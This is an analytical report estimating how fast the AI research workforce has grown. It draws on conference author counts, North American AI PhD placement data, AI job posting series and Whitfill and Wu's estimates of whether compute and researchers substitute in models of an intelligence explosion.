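Google is far more visible at the machine learning conferences. IntuitionLabs, a software company, repeats Google's own count of 175 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, or 3.3% of the total. Paper Copilot lists 580 for Google at ICML 2024, ahead of Tsinghua University's 363, but that is probably a count of authors, since 580 papers would be 22% of all the papers ICML accepted. The two Google figures can't be combined into a trend.

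Google's 175 papers are also few for a company of its size. Google DeepMind alone had an estimated 6,700 staff in September 2025, or about 38 people per paper even if DeepMind wrote all of them.

### Labs that seldom publish

Unlike most of the other problems with this series, secrecy can hide a real speed-up. OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS in 2020, in a paper that described the model's size and training data. In 2023 it published its GPT-4 report outside any conference and disclosed neither. A researcher who worked on GPT-3 could therefore appear in the conference records for 2020 but not 2023, despite still doing similar work at OpenAI.

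The decline in industry's share of papers could be explained by labs publishing less per researcher or by faster growth at universities. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many researchers each lab had every year and how many of them published, but the contributor lists in model reports are too inconsistent to provide the headcounts.

Hiring at the labs would barely change the totals even if every researcher there published. OpenAI had perhaps 500 to 1,000 research staff at the end of 2025. The upper figure is about 0.3% of the 308,600 people who posted a computer science paper that year. If OpenAI doubled its research staff in a year, the total would rise by at most about 0.3%, far less than its usual variation from year to year.

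The records support rapid growth in the field as a whole, both before and after 2022. The number of authors grew about 1.2x a year in computer science, 1.3x in its AI categories and 1.5x at ICLR, over somewhat different periods. The evidence that growth accelerated after 2022 is much weaker. It comes from ICLR, a comparison with the slump of 2020 to 2022, and a surge in 2026 that AI tools and resubmissions probably inflated.

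None of this rules out a sharp acceleration at the frontier labs, which can grow much faster than the field by hiring people already in it. A professor who leaves a university for Anthropic and stops publishing adds to the lab's headcount but no longer appears in conference author counts.

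## New AI doctorates and the move into industry

New PhD graduates are a small but well-recorded source of researchers for AI companies. University departments in North America report their graduates' first jobs, and these records cover several years before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. They count graduates entering industry rather than all the researchers working there.

### How the Taulbee Survey counts doctorates

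The main source is the Taulbee Survey, run every year since 1974 by the Computing Research Association, an organization of North American computing departments. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) describes the method. Each fall the association contacts departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computer science, computer engineering or information. The departments, rather than the graduates, report how many doctorates they awarded, in which specialties, and what kind of job each graduate took. Each edition covers degrees awarded from July to the following June, so the 2022 figures end about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

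Many departments don't reply to the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey. The response rate was 61% in both 2018 and 2022 but only 50% in 2024. It rose to 62% in 2025, according to the *Taulbee Survey 2025*, but only because the association invited 226 departments instead of 314. The number of replies fell from 157 to 141. The federal Survey of Earned Doctorates, which surveys graduates directly, has had response rates above 90% since 1957, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

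The best-known series on AI doctorates comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It uses only part of the Taulbee data. The 2024 survey shows how many people drop out at each step:

| Group in the 2024 survey | Doctorates |
|---|---|
| All computing fields | 2,352 |
| Specialty in AI or machine learning | 545 |
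| Of these, known to be in the US or Canada | 463 |
| With a job there in industry, academia or government | 442 |
| With a job there in industry | 288 |
| With a research job there in industry | 213 |

Stanford HAI's total for 2024, the 442 in the fourth row, leaves out 103 of the 545 AI doctorates (19%), mostly because departments didn't know where those graduates had gone.

Stanford HAI's series misses far more people than that, because another 545 doctorates in the Taulbee Survey have no recorded specialty. About 30% of those with a known specialty were in AI, and the same share of the unknown group would raise the AI total to around 710. The survey also misses graduates of departments that didn't reply. It counted 2,173 doctorates in 2023, while OECD figures, which Stanford HAI also reports, show about 3,200 in information and communication technologies (ICT) in the United States and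 Canada. The fields don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that the survey reached about two thirds of graduates. If so, the true number of AI doctorates was around 1,000 a year, and Stanford HAI's series covers less than half of them.

The count also depends on whether AI includes robotics and computer vision, which the survey lists as a separate specialty. Including them would raise the number entering industry in 2024 from 288 to 348.

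### Growth before and after 2022

In 2004, 21% of new AI doctorates in North America went into industry, but by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies could offer researchers much more computing power. In 2021, their image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Companies also built 96% of the largest AI models that year, up from 11% in 2010.

Stanford HAI's figures continue the story to 2024:

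| Year | AI doctorates with known jobs | Entered industry | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 76 | 49% |
| 2014 | 136 | 85 | 63% |
| 2016 | 201 | 134 | 67% |
| 2018 | 238 | 162 | 68% |
| 2019 | 249 | 180 | 72% |
| 2020 | 219 | 153 | 70% |
| 2021 | 281 | 195 | 69% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 77% |
| 2023 | 388 | 278 | 72% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 65% |

The share of new AI PhDs entering industry peaked before ChatGPT came out and has since fallen by 12 percentage points. The number entering industry stayed nearly flat, at 280 and then 288, while most of the additional graduates went to universities. One of Stanford HAI's chapter highlights wrongly describes the share, rather than the number, as flat since 2022.

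Multiplying the number of doctorates by the industry share gives the yearly flow into industry, which grew at these rates:

| Period | AI doctorates | Entered industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 1.06x a year | 1.10x a year |
| 2018 to 2022 | 1.11x a year | 1.15x a year |
| 2022 to 2024 | 1.10x a year | 1.01x a year |

On these figures, growth in the number of people entering industry each year appears to have sped up after 2021, from 6% a year to 14%. The number almost stopped growing after 2022, but 2022 was an unusual year, with 44% more people entering industry than in 2021.

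Falling response rates also hide some of the recent growth, since the number of departments that replied fell from 182 in 2022 to 157 in 2024. Per responding department, the number of new doctorates entering industry grew 1.13x a year from 2018 to 2022 and 1.09x a year afterwards, a much smaller slowdown than in the totals. This correction is rough because the departments that stopped replying may have been smaller than average.

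The 2024 dip in the industry share may also have been temporary. The Computing Research Association now tracks a fixed group of 63 departments, which avoids the problem of changing respondents. Across all computing fields, industry's share of their graduates' jobs fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. The number of computer science doctorates from these departments rose 16% from 2024 to 2025. If AI doctorates followed both trends, about 370 new AI PhDs entered industry in 2025, and that number has grown about 10% a year since 2022, still a little slower than before.

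Stanford HAI's series, summed from 2010, gives a total of 889 new AI PhDs who had entered industry by 2018, 1,697 by 2022 and 2,263 by 2024. This total grew about 1.18x a year from 2018 to 2022 and 1.15x a year from 2022 to 2024, which shows no sign of acceleration. It leaves out people who joined before 2010 and still counts those who later left industry.

### Why a flat share says little about demand

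The number of new AI PhDs entering industry each year grew 3.7-fold between 2010 and 2022. The total number of graduates grew 2.4-fold, and industry's share of them rose from 49% to 77%, which multiplied the number entering industry by another 1.6. A further rise in that share could multiply the number by at most 1.3, even if universities and governments hired none of the graduates.

Companies' demand for AI doctorates could therefore triple with hardly any change in the figures. The extra demand would raise salaries or lead companies to outbid one another for the same graduates. Even if all 442 people in the 2024 series had joined companies, the number entering industry would have grown only 1.26x a year since 2022, compared with 2.2x a year for OpenAI's headcount.

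The fall in industry's share of new AI doctorates also isn't good evidence that companies wanted fewer people. Stanford HAI argues that the fall challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities, but 83 of the 145 AI doctorates who took academic jobs in 2024 became postdocs or researchers rather than professors or teachers. Many of these posts last only a few years. The survey records first jobs, so a postdoc who joins Anthropic in 2026 still counts as having gone into academia.

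The number of graduates also responds to demand very slowly. Siek and Batten allow about five years for a doctorate, so someone who applied because of ChatGPT would typically graduate around 2028 or 2029. At the departments in the fixed group, applications for computing doctorates rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025. But new enrollments in computer science fell from a peak of 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025, including a 15% drop in the last year. The Computing Research Association thinks the number of doctorates may be at or near its peak.

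### Doctorates compared with hiring at the labs

Even a generous count of new AI doctorates is now small compared with staff growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. The following table uses the two labs' combined staff growth, under the assumption that every AI PhD graduate in Stanford HAI's series who entered industry joined one of them.

| Period | Staff added per year | AI doctorates entering industry per year | Largest share they could fill |
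|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | about 70 | 181 | All |
| 2023 | 610 | 278 | 46% |
| 2024 | about 1,770 | 288 | 16% |
| 2025 to March 2026 | about 3,900 | 288 (2024 figure) | 7% |

Before 2023, the supply of new doctorates was more than twice the two labs' total growth. By 2025, it could have filled only about 7% of new positions. The true maximum is somewhat higher because the series misses many graduates. If about 620 of an estimated 1,000 AI doctorates entered industry each year, they could have filled 16% of the positions. The labs also hire to replace people who leave, so new doctorates could have filled a smaller share of all hires.

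Most of those positions were not in research, so doctorates matter more than the table suggests. If researchers made up 12% to 30% of the added staff, the range considered earlier for Anthropic, the two labs added roughly 470 to 1,170 researchers a year. The 213 AI doctorates who took industry research jobs in 2024 could have filled 18% to 45% of those places. The estimated 460 such people a year across all departments could have filled 39% to 98%.

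OpenAI and Anthropic can't have hired all 460, because Google, Meta, Microsoft, chip makers, banks and hundreds of startups recruit from the same group. If the two labs hired one in five, a share chosen only for illustration, new doctorates would have filled between 8% and 20% of their new research positions. New doctorates could plausibly make up a noticeable minority of the labs' researchers, but the labs could not have grown as they did by hiring mainly from this group.

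### Where the other researchers come from

#### People without doctorates

Many research engineers never did a doctorate. Recruitment firm Burtch Works' *Overview & Outlook* (2026) puts the share of AI professionals with a PhD at about 24%, down from 27% a year earlier, while the share with only a bachelor's degree rose from 8% to 21%. This is weak evidence about frontier labs, which probably employ a higher share of people with doctorates than the average company. The sharp rise in the bachelor's share may also reflect a change in the sample more than a change in hiring.

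Universities produce far more graduates below the doctorate. In 2024 about 95,000 people in the United States earned a master's degree in a field related to AI software, 82% more than in 2022, according to Stanford HAI. The category is broad and includes computer programming and applied mathematics, so most of these graduates will never work on a frontier model. Still, if one in a hundred became a research engineer, that would be about 950 people a year, roughly the number who earn AI doctorates in North America.

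Software engineers who retrain are harder to count. They may learn machine learning at work and change teams without changing employers, in which case the move doesn't appear in graduation or hiring records.

#### Professors

Companies also hire professors. The number of AI faculty leaving American universities for industry rose about eightfold after 2006, much faster than the number of computer science faculty as a whole. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. Their later papers tended to be less novel and less influential, although that could partly reflect what companies allow them to publish.

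Few computing faculty leave for non-academic jobs. In the 2024 Taulbee Survey, the responding departments had about 9,000 faculty members, of whom 278 left, 34 of them for non-academic jobs. In 2025 it was 20 of 267, or 7.5%, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. These figures cover all computing faculty, so the number in AI must be lower. They probably miss professors who take leave or split their time between a university and a company.

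The responding departments also hired 55 people from industry in 2025, nearly three times as many as they lost to non-academic jobs, though at least 15 of the 55 became teaching professors. The departure of 20 or 30 professors a year cannot account for much of the growth in lab staff, though it may matter a great deal to a particular research group.

#### Immigrants and graduates of foreign universities

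Much of the immigration into American AI research takes place before the doctorate, so adding a separate immigration estimate to the North American doctorate figures above would count many people twice. Of the 2024 computing doctorate recipients whose residency was known, 61% were neither citizens nor permanent residents of the country where they studied. Of the AI doctorate recipients whose location was known, 95% were in the United States or Canada after graduating. Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged international enrollment.

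People who trained elsewhere are a genuine addition to this supply. The OECD figures list these numbers of ICT doctorates:

| Country | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,759 | 2,874 |
| United Kingdom | 1,156 | 1,218 |
| Germany | 1,008 | 1,004 |
| France | 733 | 830 |
| South Korea | 617 | 585 |
| Canada | 309 | 324 |

The 15 countries with the most ICT doctorates in the OECD data awarded about 9,200 in 2023, nearly two thirds of them outside North America. If 30% were in AI, as in the Taulbee Survey, that would be about 2,700 AI doctorates a year. The data leave out China and India, so the world total must be considerably higher. The labs can recruit from a much larger group than the Taulbee Survey covers. But the OECD data don't include first jobs, and two years are too few to establish a trend, so the counts cannot show whether the flow into industry sped up.

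#### Other companies

The labs probably hire many of their researchers from other companies. Wu and colleagues found that technical job advertisements at American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience, which few new PhDs would have unless the labs counted their years of study. The long-term shift away from university jobs has also created a large group of experienced people to hire. According to NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, 185 of the 391 new computing doctorate recipients with definite jobs other than postdocs in 2004 were going to work outside academia. In 2024, 994 of 1,372 were.

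### Moves between companies and entry into the field

A lab's new hire may or may not add to the number of researchers in industry, depending on what the person did before:

| Previous position | Adds to the lab's research staff | Adds to research staff in industry | Adds to AI researchers everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher at another company | Yes | No | No |
| Professor or postdoc in AI | Yes | Yes | No |
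| Doctoral student in AI | Yes | Yes | Only if students don't count as researchers |
| Software engineer new to AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who moves from a company in London to one in San Francisco increases the number of AI researchers in the United States but not worldwide. A software engineer who transfers to the AI team at their own company adds to the number of researchers in industry without changing the company's total headcount.

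Suppose an industry has 10,000 AI researchers, 1,000 of them at frontier labs. In a year, the labs hire 700 researchers from other companies and 300 newcomers, and the other companies don't replace the people they lose. The labs' research staff grows 2.0x, but the industry's grows only 1.03x. If the other companies replaced those 700 people with retrained engineers, the industry's research staff would grow 1.10x, and the labs' hiring would indirectly have brought 700 more people into AI research.

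## AI job postings across the economy

Job advertisements are the most frequently updated record of what employers across the economy want, and they cover the years before and after ChatGPT's release. But an advertisement can count as an "AI posting" even if the job has nothing to do with research.

### How an advertisement becomes an AI posting

Most published figures on AI job postings come from Lightcast, a labor market data company formerly called Burning Glass. Its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes the process. Programs copy new advertisements from job boards and company websites, and have used more than 220,000 such sources over the years. Lightcast then removes duplicates, which make up as much as 80% of what it collects. It counts advertisements from the same company for the same job title in the same place within 60 days as one posting. Finally, software tags postings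 with an average of 13 skills each, using the surrounding words to determine, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society.

A job posting counts as an AI posting if it includes at least one skill from a list of AI skills. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the list's size as more than 300 skills in ten clusters, including machine learning, robotics and generative AI. The list also covers AI ethics and governance, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026).

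The job site Indeed uses a simpler method. Its research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, calculates the share of postings on the site that contain at least one AI keyword.

Neither company's data cover every vacancy. The Atlanta Fed's *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024) cites estimates that employers post 60% to 70% of vacancies online. *Complement or substitute?* (2024), which used Lightcast data from 2018 to 2023, notes that professional and technical jobs are somewhat over-represented. In *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, O'Kane (2024) expects employers to post online many of the jobs that involve developing AI, so coverage of those jobs is probably better than average.

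### The numbers since 2018

*By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025) has the best yearly series for the United States. It applies a single list of 349 skills to 428 million Lightcast postings from 2010 to 2024. Stanford HAI also publishes Lightcast figures every year, but its list of skills changes. The table gives Stanford HAI's shares as first published in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), the 2025 edition (Kariuki, 2025) and the 2026 edition. The numbers of postings are estimates based on California's count and its share of the national total.

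| Year | AI share, one skill list (Atlanta Fed) | AI share as first published (Stanford HAI) | Number of AI postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.4% | | |
| 2019 | 1.5% | | |
| 2020 | 1.3% | | |
| 2021 | 1.5% | | |
| 2022 | 1.6% | 2.05% | 795,000 |
| 2023 | 1.3% | 1.62% | 461,000 |
| 2024 | 1.7% | 1.79% | 658,000 |
| 2025 | | 2.56% | 995,000 |

Stanford HAI's figures for the share of job postings that were for AI look too high in 2022 and 2023. The same editions give the number of AI postings in each state and their share of the state's total, which together imply that total. Adding up the states gives about 50 million postings in 2022, 1.6% of them for AI, and about 39 million in 2023, 1.2% of them for AI. For 2024 and 2025, the same calculation gives a share close to the published one.

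Measured with the same list of AI skills throughout, the AI share of job postings rose from 0.8% in 2016 to 1.4% in 2018. Growth then slowed to 1.03x a year, both from 2018 to 2022 and from 2022 to 2024. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that the share was 72% higher in 2025 than in 2022, or growth of 1.20x a year, and most of that rise came in 2025.

The number of AI postings grew 8% a year from 2022 to 2025, more slowly than their share of all postings. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that AI postings grew nearly 29% a year on average over 15 years, according to CBS News.

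The share of Indeed's US job postings that mention AI rose from 4.2% in December 2025 to nearly 5% at the end of February 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job Seeker Searches for AI Roles Have Grown* (2026). These shares are much higher than Lightcast's, presumably because Indeed counts any posting that mentions AI, even if the job requires no AI skill.

### The hiring boom and the fall of 2023

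Comparisons of AI job postings that start in 2022 begin near a peak. On Indeed, the number of postings that mention AI almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022, then fell rapidly. The fall began about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the number did not recover until late 2023.

In the Lightcast data, AI postings fell 42% from 2022 to 2023, about twice as fast as postings overall. Lightcast attributes this to large employers of AI staff, including Amazon, Deloitte and Capital One, advertising fewer jobs. Amazon also advertised relatively more jobs for drivers and packers and fewer for software developers and data scientists. The sector figures are consistent with this explanation, as the AI share of postings fell by 55% in retail but by only 4% in the information sector, which includes software publishers. A few companies' hiring plans can therefore change the national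 figure substantially.

The growth rate of AI postings depends heavily on the base year. Postings grew 1.08x a year from 2022 to 2025, but 1.47x a year from 2023 to 2025. The second rate is higher because postings fell between 2022 and 2023, so part of the later growth is a recovery.

#### A rising share and a falling number

AI's share of Indeed postings was at a record high at the end of 2025, but the number of AI postings was below its early 2022 peak. In the next table, February 2020 equals 100 and "almost tripled" is taken to mean 290. The value of 160 for all postings in early 2022 is an assumption, and the first two shares are calculated from the December 2025 share of 4.2%.

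| | February 2020 | Early 2022 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postings that mention AI | 100 | 290 | 234 |
| All postings | 100 | 160 (assumed) | 106 |
| AI share | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% |

Between early 2022 and the end of 2025, AI job postings fell by about 19% while all job postings fell by about 34%, so the AI share rose by more than a fifth. The share would have risen for any early 2022 figure for all postings above about 131.

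In the Lightcast data, AI job postings fell from about 795,000 in 2022 to 658,000 in 2024, while their share of all job postings rose from about 1.6% to 1.8%.

AI's share of job postings is useful for studying how AI spreads through the labor market, because it removes the general ups and downs of hiring. For research headcount, the number of AI postings matters more, because the share can rise when other postings fall, even if companies aren't seeking more researchers. The drop in other postings doesn't seem to be a side effect of AI. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) found no evidence that AI drove the overall slowdown.

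### How revised keyword lists create breaks

Lightcast retags its whole archive of job postings every month, so when it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could also find that skill in older postings. Each edition of the data therefore uses the same list of skills for every year, but two editions can give different figures for the same year. Stanford HAI first put the AI share of US job postings in 2022 at 2.05%, while Lightcast's later comparison implies about 1.5%.

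The problem is worse in some other countries. These are the shares that Stanford HAI published each year:

| Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.14% | 0.85% | 1.26% | 1.93% |
| Canada | 1.45% | 1.05% | 1.41% | 3.00% |
| Germany | 0.98% | 0.81% | 1.15% | 1.13% |
| France | 0.84% | 1.07% | 1.10% | 0.99% |
| Spain | 1.33% | 1.35% | 1.24% | 3.31% |

By these figures, the British share rose 48% from 2023 to 2024, but Lightcast's *Quantifying AI* (2025) reports a 2% rise in British demand for AI skills. Almost all of the increase in the table may come from comparing figures from two editions.

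Spain's share nearly tripled in 2025, but it is hard to believe that hiring changed that much. In November 2025 Lightcast introduced a new model for tagging skills in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch, and warned users to expect shifts. It also added new sources that raised its count of Spanish postings for 2025 by about 20%. The German and French shares fell slightly that year, so the new model didn't move every country's share in the same direction.

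Retagging old postings with an updated list of AI keywords can't correct for changes in vocabulary. No employer asked for ChatGPT skills in 2019, so adding "ChatGPT" to the list raises the count only for 2023 and later. If a company advertises the same marketing job in 2021 and 2025 and adds a line about AI tools to the second advertisement, only that one counts as an AI posting, although the work may have hardly changed.

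In 2026 Lightcast added 24 skills and a new cluster for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The cluster can explain only part of the latest jump in AI's share of US job postings. That share rose by 0.77 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, while the cluster's share rose by 0.17 points, from 0.06% to 0.23%.

Measured growth in AI job postings depends heavily on whose definition is used. State of AI, a secondary source, cites a University of Maryland series in which the AI share of job postings rose from 0.28% in 2022 to 1.13% in 2025, or 1.59x a year, compared with 1.20x a year in Lightcast's data.

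### Jobs that build AI and jobs that use it

O'Kane, who was Lightcast's research director, notes that counts based on a list of AI skills can combine people who build AI with people who only use it, and warns that some employers may mention AI because it is fashionable. One remedy is to count only postings that name at least one specific skill, such as a particular technique.

The closest thing to a direct split comes from Indeed Hiring Lab, which analyzed the words around AI terms in several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025. Software sorted the mentions into themes, and each posting went into one group:

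| What the mention of AI was about | Share of AI postings |
|---|---|
| Developing AI or using it directly | 52% |
| No clear theme | about 25% |
| AI tools for recruiting | 13.6% |
| Matching trucks with loads | 1% |

The remaining postings were about systems design or AI-powered customer services. In the recruiting group, many employers were simply telling applicants that AI would help process their applications. This accounted for 95% of AI mentions in food preparation jobs.

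Even the 52% includes jobs writing prompts as well as jobs building models. More than 60% of the AI postings in marketing, management, and arts and entertainment fell into this group, and few of those jobs involve developing models. Jobs building models therefore made up at most about half of AI postings, and probably a good deal less.

#### How much of the growth belongs to each

The Indeed analysis covers a single year, so it can't be used to break down the growth since 2022, but Lightcast's skill clusters can be used to do so roughly. The clusters closest to model development are machine learning and neural networks, the second of which includes deep learning. The "artificial intelligence" cluster is much more general. The shares below are of all US postings, and one posting can belong to several clusters.

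| Skill cluster | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1.03% | 0.68% | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| Neural networks | 0.16% | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.61% | 0.46% | 0.94% | 1.70% |
| Generative AI | | 0.05% | 0.22% | 0.41% |

The share of job postings asking for machine learning skills was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2022, while the share asking for general AI skills almost tripled. The number of machine learning postings either stayed at about 400,000 or fell by about a fifth, depending on whether the 2022 total comes from the national share or from state figures. Postings asking for neural network skills grew by between 0% and about 10% a year.

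On this measure, almost none of the growth after 2022 came from postings that ask for the traditional skills of people who build models. Some postings for model builders are probably counted in the newer clusters, because a research job may now ask for experience with large language models instead of machine learning. About 38,500 postings asked for experience with large language models in 2025, up from about 5,000 in 2023. Even if all of them were for model developers not already counted under the traditional skills, they would make up only about a fifth of the 200,000 AI postings added since 2022. Many will be for engineers who build products on another company's model.

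Demand for workers who use generative AI seems to have grown faster than demand for those who build it. From 2022 to 2024, postings outside IT that asked for generative AI skills rose ninefold, while postings for generative AI engineers rose sevenfold, according to Lightcast's *The Generative AI Job Market*. Both grew from a small base. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) found that generative AI jobs made up 3 in 100,000 postings in January 2023 and 110 in 100,000 by the end of February 2024.

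Other methods could better separate technical AI jobs from jobs that only involve using AI. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) identifies employers who expect staff to use AI by searching for phrases such as "leverage AI" and "AI-assisted". Perry's *The Rise of AI in Job Postings* examines both titles and descriptions in more than 200,000 postings from the recruiting software firm Ashby. AI rarely appeared in job titles until 2024. By 2026, more than half of technical job descriptions and about a third of business ones mentioned it. A title such as "AI Engineer" is better evidence of technical AI work than a mention in the description, but most technical job titles still don't include AI.

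Degree requirements are of limited help in identifying AI research jobs. Galeano and colleagues found an AI skill in 5.3% of the 2024 postings that required a PhD or professional degree and in 4.7% of those that required a bachelor's. The first group includes doctors and lawyers, so the rate for research jobs alone is probably much higher.

### What postings say about researchers

Lightcast describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing" and cautions that they aren't the same as vacancies. If a company advertises one job every day for a year, Lightcast may count it six times.

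A company's AI staff can grow while its job postings fall. Suppose a company employs 1,000 AI specialists, loses 100 a year and hires one person for every job it posts. If it posts 300 jobs one year and 174 the next, its postings fall by 42%, as national postings did in 2023, but its staff grows to 1,200 and then to 1,274. The 2023 drop in postings is therefore evidence of slower hiring, but it doesn't show that fewer people were working on AI.

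Job postings may miss a larger share of AI specialists than of other staff. Perry found that companies filled technical jobs with AI in the title less often through ordinary applications or referrals, and more often through agencies or by approaching candidates themselves.

Job postings suggest that growth slowed after 2022 for skills close to model development. Machine learning's share of US postings rose from 0.1% in 2013 to 0.5% in 2020, or roughly 1.26x a year, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The share was flat from 2022 to 2025. The figures for the two periods come from different editions, so their growth rates can't be compared precisely, but only a very large change in definition could hide an acceleration.

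This evidence covers employers in general and can't be extended to the frontier labs. In 2023, AI postings fell by 42% nationally, while OpenAI's staff roughly doubled and Anthropic's grew 3.5x. The labs are also too small to affect the totals, since the roughly 700 openings on OpenAI's careers page in March 2026 equal less than a thousandth of a year's AI postings. The slump elsewhere may have made hiring easier for the labs, because fewer companies were competing for the same engineers.

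## Research labor in models of AI progress

Economic models of AI progress need a figure for research labor. Without a direct count, modelers use a lab's headcount or the number of researchers in a field, or they guess. The choice matters because modelers use the growth of research labor to explain past progress and to forecast how much faster progress would be if AI systems did the research.

Most of the models share one idea. AI software improves when people work on it and have computing power for their experiments, and further improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write this as

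rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is research labor and θ is a constant. F combines compute and labor into a single amount of research effort. The exponents φ and λ represent diminishing returns. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort in a given year produces less than twice the improvement, for example because teams duplicate each other's work.

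F determines how much extra researchers help when compute is short. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes costs will raise compute per researcher by σ percent. When σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and a lab can largely make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back research. When σ is 0, the lab needs them in fixed proportions, as a trucking company needs one driver per truck.

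The value of σ is central to the debate over an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems do AI research and progress keeps accelerating. If compute is fixed and σ is below 1, even unlimited labor produces a limited amount of research effort, and progress could explode only if φ were above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion on their own. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which is a much easier condition to meet.

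### Whitfill and Wu's panel

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs divided their spending between people and compute. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. The regressions use 27 firm-years (one lab in one year), although the listed years add up to only 25. Eleven of the 27 are for DeepMind.

| Input | Source | Main assumption |
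|---|---|---|
| Labor | PitchBook headcounts | Research share of staff is constant |
| Research compute | One third of training compute, as estimated by Epoch AI | The fraction is the same for every lab and year |
| Wages | DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts, then job postings, salary websites and news reports | Salary is 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Rental rates for AI chips | Each lab used particular chips in particular years |

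They then compared compute per employee with the relative price of labor:

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Here H is headcount, and σ is the slope of the line through the data. A lab that can easily replace people with compute will buy far more compute per employee as chips get cheaper, which gives a steep slope.

This baseline version produced a σ of 2.58, so compute and labor look like strong substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu also tested a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so each experiment takes more compute as models grow. That version produced a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

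#### Why the two estimates conflict

The baseline version uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages while labs used far more compute per employee. This looks like labs replacing expensive labor with cheap compute. A second version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly, even as chips got cheaper. Labs still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something as its price rises usually can't replace it easily, so in this version compute and labor look like complements.

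The second estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, which Whitfill and Wu base on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Because this version controls for training compute, the fixed ratio also removes all the variation in research compute. The −0.10 therefore reflects only how headcount moved with wages and chip prices, and any error in the headcounts affects it directly.

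The fraction of a third is doubtful. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or services for customers, which would make its research compute larger than its training compute. If the true fraction was always higher by the same factor, neither estimate would change, since the constant would absorb the difference. But both could be wrong if the fraction changed over the years.

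Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Data or method | Baseline σ | Frontier-experiments σ |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

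They describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases, which seems to overstate how robust the baseline estimate is. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. The estimate using data from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't rule out complements. The frontier-experiments estimates remain near or below zero, but they all rely on the same doubtful assumption about research compute.

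The wage data have problems too. Whitfill and Wu consider the figures from company accounts their most reliable, and they calculate DeepMind's average wage by dividing its staff costs by its headcount. Those costs jumped in 2021 and fell in 2022, probably in large part because of stock awards. Unless PitchBook's headcount followed the same pattern, the calculated wage also jumped and fell, and the regression treats that swing as a change in the price of labor.

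#### The assumption of a constant research share

PitchBook doesn't separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu state that their results are unbiased if the ratio between these groups stayed constant. The labs' job openings suggest that the research share has been falling recently, but they date from after the panel ended, so they aren't direct evidence against a constant ratio. However, OpenAI launched its first commercial product and ChatGPT during the panel period, and its research share very likely fell then too.

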